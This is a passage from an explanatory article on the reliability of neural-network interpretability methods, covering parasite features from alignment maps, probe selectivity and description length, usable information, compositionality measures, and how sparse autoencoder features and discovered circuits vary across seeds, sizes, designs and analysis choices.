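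Rotations read and write along the same direction, so they can't amplify the difference. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions. One is that d must be greater than M + t, which in the example would require a gender value above 3 instead of about 1.

They then looked for the gender rule in Pythia 1B, a model that handles normal agreement well. Their alignment map was a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and tested it on 50 new pairs. In many layers, the map made gender control the verb more strongly than a rotation alone did. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with this map and 2.03 with a rotation. The scale is logarithmic, and a score of 3.6 means the intended word becomes about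 37 times as likely relative to the alternative. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well, at 2.53 against 2.46, possibly because training the rotations also turned up parasite features there.

The gender rule is implausible because it already fails on ordinary inputs: the model doesn't write "the woman are" without intervention. Sutter and colleagues therefore also studied a plausible feature, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so there is a 1 to carry, while in 18 + 11 = 29 there isn't. Copying "no carry" from the second problem to the first should lower the answer to 81. Earlier researchers found that rotations couldn't control this feature in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map could.

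The same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Since no sensible algorithm for addition has a carry worth 7, this strongly suggests that the original result was also a parasite feature, although Llama could still represent the carry in some non-linear way.

### Activations that ordinary inputs never produce

The swap in the two-number example produced the vector (0, 1), although ordinary inputs produce only (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Makelov and colleagues saw a similar change in GPT-2. The feedforward block's output normally depended only weakly on the order of the names, but after the swap the dependence was strong and in the opposite direction.

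As Geiger and colleagues note, interchange interventions use only values that occur on actual inputs, but a combination of such values can still be new. Measured along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), the vector (0, 1) has one coordinate from the source run and one from the base run. Each value occurs in ordinary runs, but in those runs the two coordinates are always equal.

Sutter and colleagues describe a 2025 study of such cases by Satchel Grant and others, who call them "divergent representations". Grant and others call the divergence harmless if it uses only directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs. Parasite features can be pernicious without looking unusual. Their steering direction may be active for other inputs, so the altered vector can be similar to those the network often produces for other kinds of sentences.

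Rejecting every intervention that leaves the normal range would be too strict. Suppose a network with the slot code sees only the strings AA and BB, so its vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 1). We can find out which coordinate controls the first letter of the output only by trying (1, 0) or (0, 1). New combinations are also often harmless. Feng and Steinhardt created labels by extending the line between two existing ones, and the model could use them to match names with countries.

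### Checks on an apparent variable

Repeating the search with a target that the network surely doesn't compute, such as a carry worth 7, tests whether the alignment map is too flexible. If the map also finds this false target, finding the plausible one is weak evidence that the network computes it. The plausible feature may still be real, since the network could contain a genuine pathway as well as many that a map can construct.

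Removing the disconnected part of a direction exposed the illusion in GPT-2's feedforward block, where the output matrix determines which directions have no effect on later layers. This check is harder to apply to the residual stream, because every direction in it affects some later component. Makelov and colleagues counted only the part that three attention heads read, which covers 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions. They knew which heads to choose because of the earlier research. The check also doesn't rule out parasite features, whose separating direction the network may use elsewhere.

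It is more convincing to trace which components write to a direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the three heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also found that the earlier heads that signal the names' order write to the DAS direction. But for most behaviours, nobody has worked out the circuit in such detail.

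One can also look at where ordinary inputs lie. Sutter and colleagues moved activations across the whole plane that their map found and recorded the output at each point. For real agreement between subject and verb, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the gender rule and the carry, the two classes were well separated, but neither lay in the region expected for its value. The separating and steering directions were also perpendicular, which Sutter and colleagues take as a warning sign. This is weaker evidence, since a linear map can change the angle between two directions. Their criterion that the two directions must work independently is also hard to apply, because they don't fully define independence within a network.

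Deleting the apparent variable tests whether the network needs it. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that appeared to encode the carry, Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is evidence against the network using the carry feature, but it doesn't rule it out, because other components can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

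None of these checks shows that a better hypothesis is missing, so it helps to design interventions for which rival mechanisms would produce different answers. Even then, the experiment compares only the mechanisms that someone has thought of. In the middle of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' long lists, many answers matched none of their three predictions. They saw why only after plotting which clauses those answers came from and finding that they clustered around the clause indicated by the positional mechanism.

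## Whether limits on the decoder can be justified

An analyst who may use any decoder can find almost any structure in a network's vectors. This would matter much less if there were a good reason to allow only some decoders. That reason must not assume which structure the network has, or the argument would be circular.

### Random labels as a comparison

A flexible probe may learn a task from its training labels instead of finding the answer in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. "Dog" might then count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can predict such labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as

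selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

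Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes a word's identity easier to read. If so, accuracy on random labels depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, so it appeared to be the least selective of those compared, although other tests indicated the opposite. Barez and colleagues still treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property, which seems too strong.

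Selectivity also gives no reason to prefer the individual letters to the difference between them. Suppose we label the four strings at random with two labels. A linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 possible labellings perfectly and gets three of the four strings right on the other two, for an average accuracy of 96.9%. The average is the same for the slot code and the mixed code because they use the same four points. For the first letter, selectivity is therefore 3.1 points on the slot code and −21.9 on the mixed code. If the task is instead to tell whether the two letters differ, the scores swap.

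The control also has to match the shortcut the analyst suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a vector from a model's written reasoning would recover the correct answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Assigning each word a random label would not have tested for this. One control therefore gave all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they were detecting more than position.

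### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, charge for the effort of learning. Imagine a sender who has both the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on those labels, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

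L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | their vectors)

where pᵢ is the probe after i blocks. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels cost little.

A second version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | vector)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far β is from α, and the second is the average code length of the labels.

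The table gives Voita and Titov's results for ELMo, using the first version. Layer 0 contains vectors for individual words, before the model takes context into account.

| Layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Length: real tags | Length: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

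At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but encoding them took far more bits. Accuracy at this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above layer 0 with random ones, the accuracy of a similar probe on layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length grew from 192 to 294 kbits.

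The length still depends on the kind of probe, its training method and the amount of data. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that more data can reverse the ranking of two representations. Suppose the label is whether a certain subset of d bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a single bit that usually equals the label, and the other is the full list of d bits. The single bit gives better predictions when there are few examples, but with somewhat more than d examples, a suitable learner can work out which bits matter and predict perfectly from the full list. The mixed code represents the first letter in the same way that the full list represents the label, with d = 2.

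Whitney and colleagues propose that the analyst set an acceptable level of error and then measure how much data a probe needs to reach it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting the best accuracy at every level of probe complexity instead of a single score. Both proposals make the choice of decoder visible but still leave it to the analyst. Even the summary score in *Pareto Probing* is undefined until someone sets an upper limit on complexity.

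### Information for a particular reader

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject limits on probes. They argue that the purpose of probing is to measure how much information a representation has about a property. Any probe gives a lower bound on that amount, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend always using the best probe available. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the answer.

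This argument is valid if we want to know how much information a representation contains. But the plain text already contains at least as much, so Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a reader may use. The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average cost that any rule in V achieves:

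H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|X)]

Usable information is the reduction in this cost compared with predicting Y without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The choice of V also determines how success is measured. If V contains every possible rule, the measure is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions whose errors follow a fixed normal distribution, the measure is the variance that a linear regression explains, up to a change of units.

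For the slot code, a linear reader that outputs probabilities can get arbitrarily close to one bit of usable information about the first letter. For the mixed code, it gets zero, because it can do no better than assign each letter a probability of ½. Adding |x₁ − x₂| as an input raises this to one bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, as decrypting a message does for someone without the key, even though it can't create mutual information.

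Some methods try to remove a sensitive trait, such as gender or race, from a representation by training it until a classifier can no longer predict the trait. Xu and colleagues also found that, on three standard datasets, other types of classifier usually recovered more about the trait than the type used in training. The claim that a representation no longer contained gender was therefore true only for a particular set of classifiers.

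Usable information makes the dependence on a decoder precise but doesn't remove it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes usable information as depending on both the predictive model and the representation. The definition works well when we have a particular reader in mind and know its abilities, but otherwise it gives no reason to choose one V over another.

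### The simplest description

One could instead look for the simplest way to build the vectors from parts. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, defines a measure called tree reconstruction error (TRE). The analyst specifies the parts of each input and how they are grouped, then chooses a distance δ and a composition function ∗, which combines two vectors into one. A computer searches for the part vectors that best rebuild the network's vectors, and TRE is the average error that remains:

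TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(network's vector, rebuilt vector)

For two-letter strings, the rebuilt vector is a ∗ b, where a and b are the two letters' vectors. Let δ be ordinary distance, and let each letter have one vector (x, y) that it keeps in both positions. The table compares two composition functions.

| Composition function | Slot code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Copy: (x of first letter, y of second) | 0 | ½ |
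| Compare: (difference between the two x values, ignoring sign, y of second) | ½ | 0 |

Both perfect scores come from setting A to (0,0) and B to (1,1). With the second function, for example, AB becomes (|0 − 1|, 1) = (1,1), as the mixed code requires. So the mixed code is perfectly compositional if comparison is allowed as a way of composing.

Andreas proves that if no two inputs have the same description in terms of parts, some composition function brings TRE to zero, because it can look up the right vector for each combination. He concludes that some prior restriction on the function is practically unavoidable. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) compares the error with the error for randomly assigned parts. This helps to detect representations that are easy to rebuild from any parts, but it gives no basis for choosing between copying and comparing.

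Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, try to avoid that choice by charging for the function's complexity. They use Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Let Z be a large collection of a network's vectors. The program describes each vector by a "sentence" of discrete symbols and uses a function f to turn sentences into vectors. Together the sentences form W. Compositionality is then

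C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

The score divides the length of the whole program by the length of f plus the bits needed to correct its errors. A high score therefore requires vectors that vary a great deal but can be computed from their sentences by a short rule. With 10 words and three-word sentences, a lookup table needs 1,000 entries, while a function that gives each word a vector and joins the three needs only 10 entries.

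The analyst doesn't have to supply the sentences for C(Z), because W is whatever gives the shortest program. This is an advance on TRE, where the analyst chooses the parts. But if all four strings are equally likely, C(Z) is exactly the same for the slot code and the mixed code, because both produce the same four vectors equally often and C(Z) ignores which string each vector came from. The simplest description of either code has one symbol per coordinate. In the slot code, those symbols are the two letters. In the mixed code, they are the second letter and whether the letters differ. It is sensible to describe each code by its own natural parts, but this doesn't settle whether the mixed code represents the first letter.

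Elmoznino and colleagues' second measure, which uses sentences supplied by the analyst, can address that question. If the sentences are the original strings, f must make an extra comparison for the mixed code, so the mixed code scores slightly lower. If the sentences instead state the second letter and whether the letters differ, f needs the extra step for the slot code.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. For two general-purpose languages, the difference is at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. This is negligible when we measure the complexity of a huge dataset, but it may not be negligible in a ratio. Suppose f reproduces the slot code exactly and takes 50 bits in one language and 100 in another. Each random string takes 2 bits, so 10,000 strings take 20,000. Ignoring small overheads, C(Z) is 20,050/50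 = 401 in the first language and 20,100/100 = 201 in the second. More data doesn't close the gap, because the denominator is the length of f, which stays the same.

The choice of language matters much less when the difference in complexity is large, as it is between an additive code for six-letter strings and a lookup table with an entry for every string. A language that could describe an arbitrary table of that size briefly would have to contain the table already. Simplicity is therefore a good reason to reject decoders that work like lookup tables, including the alignment map in the proof by Sutter and colleagues, but it is a poor guide for choosing between decoders that differ by one comparison.

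In practice, C(Z) also can't be computed exactly, because that would require searching all programs. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated it for artificial data whose structure they knew, but for trained systems they estimated only the measure that takes the sentences as given. In one experiment, pairs of networks invented messages for objects. After ordinary training, the estimated score was 1, the lowest possible, so the messages didn't help describe the objects. The score was higher when the researchers periodically reset the networks and began their training on the previous generation's messages, a procedure known to encourage simple languages.

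### What the next layer can read

The obvious choice is to model the decoder on the network's own later layers. The usual argument for linear decoders is that a single downstream unit could extract the same information. Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists use linear decoding as a rule of thumb for what another part of the brain could easily extract.

But a layer has many units, and two are enough to compute |x₁ − x₂|, which recovers the first letter of the mixed code. A feedforward block in a transformer has this form: one matrix, a non-linear function and a second matrix. Whether the "next layer" can read the first letter therefore depends on whether the term means one unit or one block.

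Allowing only linear decoders can also be too permissive, because a linear probe can read directions that the network's weights don't use, such as the disconnected directions in GPT-2 Small. If the aim is to model the next layer, we should use its actual weights rather than every linear function. This gives a definite answer for that layer, but information that it only passes on may matter in later layers.

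Róbert Csordás and others found a clear counterexample to the linear limit in 2024, as Geiger and colleagues recount. Csordás's team trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as an order of magnitude. In a simplified version for two letters, the first letter adds 1 and the second adds 0.1, each to its own coordinate.

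| String | A coordinate | B coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.1 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | 0.1 |
| BA | 0.1 | 1 |
| BB | 0 | 1.1 |

The four points lie on a straight line in the order AA, AB, BA, BB, so the second letter alternates along it. A linear decoder can divide the line at only one point, so it can't recover the second letter. It can recover the first by checking which coordinate is larger. If a decoder then subtracts 1 from that coordinate, whichever coordinate is now larger gives the second letter. A recurrent network can carry out these operations one after another as it writes its output, so a linear test at the first step would miss a letter that the network uses at the second.

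This code is nevertheless a sum of fixed contributions. AA + BB equals AB + BA, since both sides are (1.1, 1.1), and the code is a tensor product representation whose role vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0.1. A code can therefore be a linear combination of its parts even when no linear decoder can recover every part. An analyst who tested only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the second letter was missing, but would find it by trying to rebuild the vectors from their parts.

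Whether pretrained language models use such codes is less clear. Sutter and colleagues cite what they call strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, but Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. They disagree partly about what counts as non-linear encoding. The circle that represents the days of the week is curved, but it lies in a plane. An analyst can change the day by replacing the coordinates in that plane, so the finding does not require a non-linear alignment map. The same applies to the curved surfaces that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama in 2026, as long as each surface lies in dimensions that no other variable shares.

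The first study of OthelloGPT needed non-linear probes to read the board accurately because it classified pieces as black or white instead of as the current player's or the opponent's. This need for non-linear probes made OthelloGPT look like a better example at the time. A piece is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if neither is true, so its colour depends on an exclusive-or, like the first letter in the mixed code.

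The lack of a clear example in language models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the studies that Geiger and colleagues list, on topics such as arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall, tested only for linear structure. Searching with powerful non-linear maps would not settle the question either, because such maps succeed even on untrained networks.

### Predicting what the network will do next

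In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, their August 2025 reply to the triviality theorem, Geiger and colleagues place the limit elsewhere. They allow any alignment map when the question is whether a network implements an algorithm, because the map lets an analyst change one variable without changing the others. They think a causal explanation of a single network, for a fixed set of inputs at a fixed moment, needs nothing more.

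But researchers are almost never in that position. They observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know what happens outside it, and they may also want to predict how a network will change with further training. The tasks are also open-ended, so no list of examples defines them. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who sees two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the same ability should extend to arrows that point up or down, provided that the child can tell up from down, and a failure to extend would show that the child never had the general ability.

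This also gives a reason to prefer a simple algorithm to one that fits better. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as the same and so gives a wrong answer. An algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly. But we could not then say that the network had misrepresented the pair, because it would be doing what its algorithm required. To call the answer a mistake, we must regard the simpler algorithm as the better explanation even though it fits less well.

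Some evidence supports the link between algorithms and prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. Those variables helped predict whether a model would perform well on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

The maps for untrained Pythia models are a harder test because they worked on new sentences. A map's success on new inputs therefore can't be enough. The requirement becomes stricter if the new inputs differ more from those used to find the map, and Sutter and colleagues' search failed on the largest untrained model when the names were also new. This fits the reply, although a failed search doesn't prove that no map exists.

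A simpler check is to look at what the untrained model does without intervention, which interchange intervention accuracy does not measure. The algorithm predicts that the model will complete the sentence with the right name, but the model doesn't. Requiring the algorithm to predict runs without interventions as well would exclude the untrained models, and the small ones that never learn the task, without limiting the map. The same requirement counts against parasite features such as the gender rule, even though linear maps can produce them.

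However, ordinary runs can't distinguish between two algorithms that both solve the task. Further training might, if we would expect different results from each algorithm. Consider again the circuit that never compares the second pair, although a map can find a variable for that comparison. Suppose we train a system separately to tell whether the arrows in the second pair match. If the system has a component for that comparison and the training improves it, the system should also do better on the full task with arrows. We have no reason to expect this benefit in the circuit, because it has no such component. But if we relied on the variable that the map found, we would expect the benefit there too.

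Geiger and colleagues think an algorithm will support such predictions only if its variables are "native" to how the system works. They give no way to recognise native variables in advance, so an analyst can't use the idea to choose which maps to try. They also expect the right limits to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. If so, the relativist is right that no single class of decoders is correct for every purpose. But once an analyst has said what an explanation should predict, the network's behaviour determines whether the prediction is right, and the analyst can't change that by choosing another map.

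## Whether different analyses find the same features and circuits

Two careful analysts can study the same network by accepted methods and report different parts. What we should conclude depends on why they disagree. The cause may be estimation noise, from limited data or from where each analyst's training run happened to end, in which case more data or training should bring the results closer together. The network may also be redundant, with several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, and each analyst may have found a different one. Or the two reports may be equivalent descriptions that divide the network differently but agree about everything it does, just as the same distance can be given in miles or kilometres.

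### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same activations from Pythia 160M, in the same order. Each feature has one vector that reads it from the activations and another that writes it into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the reading vectors and once for the writing vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features met this standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

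Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its written description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active, compared with an average of 0.72. The feature it was paired with in another SAE responds to characters inside longer words, so an analyst who had trained only that SAE would probably have missed the citation feature.

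Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. A feature counted as reappearing if another SAE had any writing vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. About half the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%). These figures aren't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ.

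The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction. Their descriptions were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable features.

Too little training explains only part of the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for longer, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

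Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because different sets of features can describe the same data equally well. Suppose part of a representation is a point on a circle, with all angles equally common. Three features at 0°, 120° and 240° can rebuild any such point from the nearest two. Three features at 60°, 180° and 300° can do the same with the same average activation, so the training loss is the same for both sets. But each feature is 60° from its closest counterparts in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the matching rule would count no features as shared. A sparsity penalty rules out most ways of mixing features, but not a rotation that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues expect this kind of disagreement wherever a concept lies on a curved surface.

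Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. The unstable features spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, however, which makes this overlap less striking. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

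### Changing the size of the dictionary

The analyst chooses how many features an SAE has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size yields a canonical set of features, which they define as unique, complete and made up only of features that don't divide further.

To test for missing features, single features from an SAE with 1,536 features were inserted into one with 768, both trained on GPT-2 Small. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Reconstruction usually improved when the inserted feature had a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE, which was true of 657 of the 1,536. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

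Other features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features of a smaller one. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations, just as it can favour a single black-cat feature over separate features for "black" and "cat". To take them apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 writing vectors of a large SAE. It rebuilt each vector from about four pieces. The pieces for an Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

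The pieces also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of similar size. So whether Einstein is one part or several depends partly on how many features the analyst allows. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the large SAE's vectors, so they leave out much of what distinguishes its features.

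### Changing the design

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each SAE design works well only if concepts have a certain shape in activation space. In a standard ReLU SAE, a feature is active for every vector on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. JumpReLU SAEs, which give each feature a learned threshold, have the same limitation. A top-k SAE keeps only the k most active features for each input, so the region where a feature is active can have a more complicated shape. But k is the same for every input, however many dimensions its concept needs.

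Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial clusters of points. In a plane, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs isolated an outlying cluster perfectly. For a cluster closer to the centre, which no straight line could separate from the rest, their best features never scored above 0.5, where 1 means no errors. The researchers' own design, SpaDE, which activates features according to an input's distance from learned reference points, scored 1 on both clusters. In a second test, on clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, top-k SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded its number of dimensions.

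These tests measure how well each design isolates known concepts, not how many features two designs share. They do show that one design can miss a concept that another captures. Hindupur and colleagues don't present SpaDE as right for every network, since it assumes that concepts lie at a distance from one another.

The design also affects how well results repeat. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2, all with 16,384 features:

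| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU design is the most reproducible, but it explains the least variance and is one of the designs that failed on the inner cluster. Runs of one design can agree because they all miss the same things, so agreement across seeds is weak evidence that the features come from the network rather than from the design.

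SAEs can be made more reproducible with little loss of accuracy, though. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several top-k SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary top-k SAE. This method takes several training runs, and nobody has shown that a single run could do as well.

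### Features of networks that have learned nothing

A feature can have a plausible description even if the network did not learn it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted SAEs to Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs' feature descriptions and reconstructions scored about as well as they did for trained models. Random layers preserve some of the structure already present in text.

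Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds distinguishes a trained model from one with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs to a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply and most features became unstable, although their descriptions could still score highly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such cases as a problem of statistics. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it ran a great many tests without correcting for their number. For neural networks, the paper proposes running the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculating

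p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In one trial, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from every layer of the language model BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech outperformed the copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it comes directly from the words.

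Beating a randomised network is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges. Two incompatible explanations can both clear it.

### One behaviour, several circuits

The same paper therefore examines when evidence singles out one explanation. This depends on which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations are admissible and how error is measured. Together, these three choices closely resemble a decoding scheme. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only admissible one with the lowest error, ignoring differences between explanations that the analyst has declared harmless.

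Its worked example is a network with one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, we keep its units and fix the others at 0.

| Units kept | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
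| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four circuits reproduce the network's ordinary behaviour. Choosing the smallest still leaves two, A alone and B alone, and no general preference for simplicity favours either one because the units are interchangeable. More data on ordinary behaviour wouldn't help, since the ambiguity comes from redundancy rather than noise. The two interventions identify the right circuit, because only the one with both units predicts both results. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the pathways.

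Maxime Méloux and others (2025) looked for equally good explanations of the same behaviour in networks small enough to list every candidate. According to Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), they found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many incompatible circuits were both accurate and minimal, and that networks with random weights also had multiple explanations.

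One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose the output is on when at least one of two hidden units is on. The task determines what the output means, but we can let "on" stand for either true or false in each hidden unit. The circuit computes "P or Q" if "on" means true in both units, and "not both P and Q" if it means false in both. The four possible labellings give four different truth tables, but these are equivalent descriptions because they differ only in how the units are labelled.

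### Seven choices in one circuit search

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the results of circuit discovery vary in GPT-2 Small, using the task of completing "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the name of the other person in the prompt. Circuit discovery methods estimate how much each connection between components matters and keep the most important ones. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation: the objective used to score connections, what replaces a removed activation, which altered prompts supply the replacements, how to measure success, the threshold that sets the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts and the random seed that selects them.

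One of the seven objectives crashed in every run. The other six gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold. On average, two of these circuits shared 14% of their combined connections, but the median pair shared only 4%. The 14% average is about 45 times what chance would give for two circuits of the median size, which is 200 of the 32,491 connections.

Mahale also turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and whether it is concentrated in the early, middle or late layers. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) described a small circuit in the late layers.

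Estimation noise from the choice of prompts hardly contributed to the disagreement. Holding the seed fixed lowered the rate of disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, while holding the measure of success fixed lowered it to 59.4%. Different measures can test for different properties, so two analysts who use them can disagree without either having made a mistake. In the network with units A and B, either unit alone is enough to produce the right output, so a measure of sufficiency can select A alone. A measure of how much damage removal does would select both, since removing only one changes nothing.

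Much of the disagreement was also about size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, statements about where they were concentrated differed for 27.1% of pairs, against 38.2% for random circuits. So the searches found something about the network, though less than one would hope.

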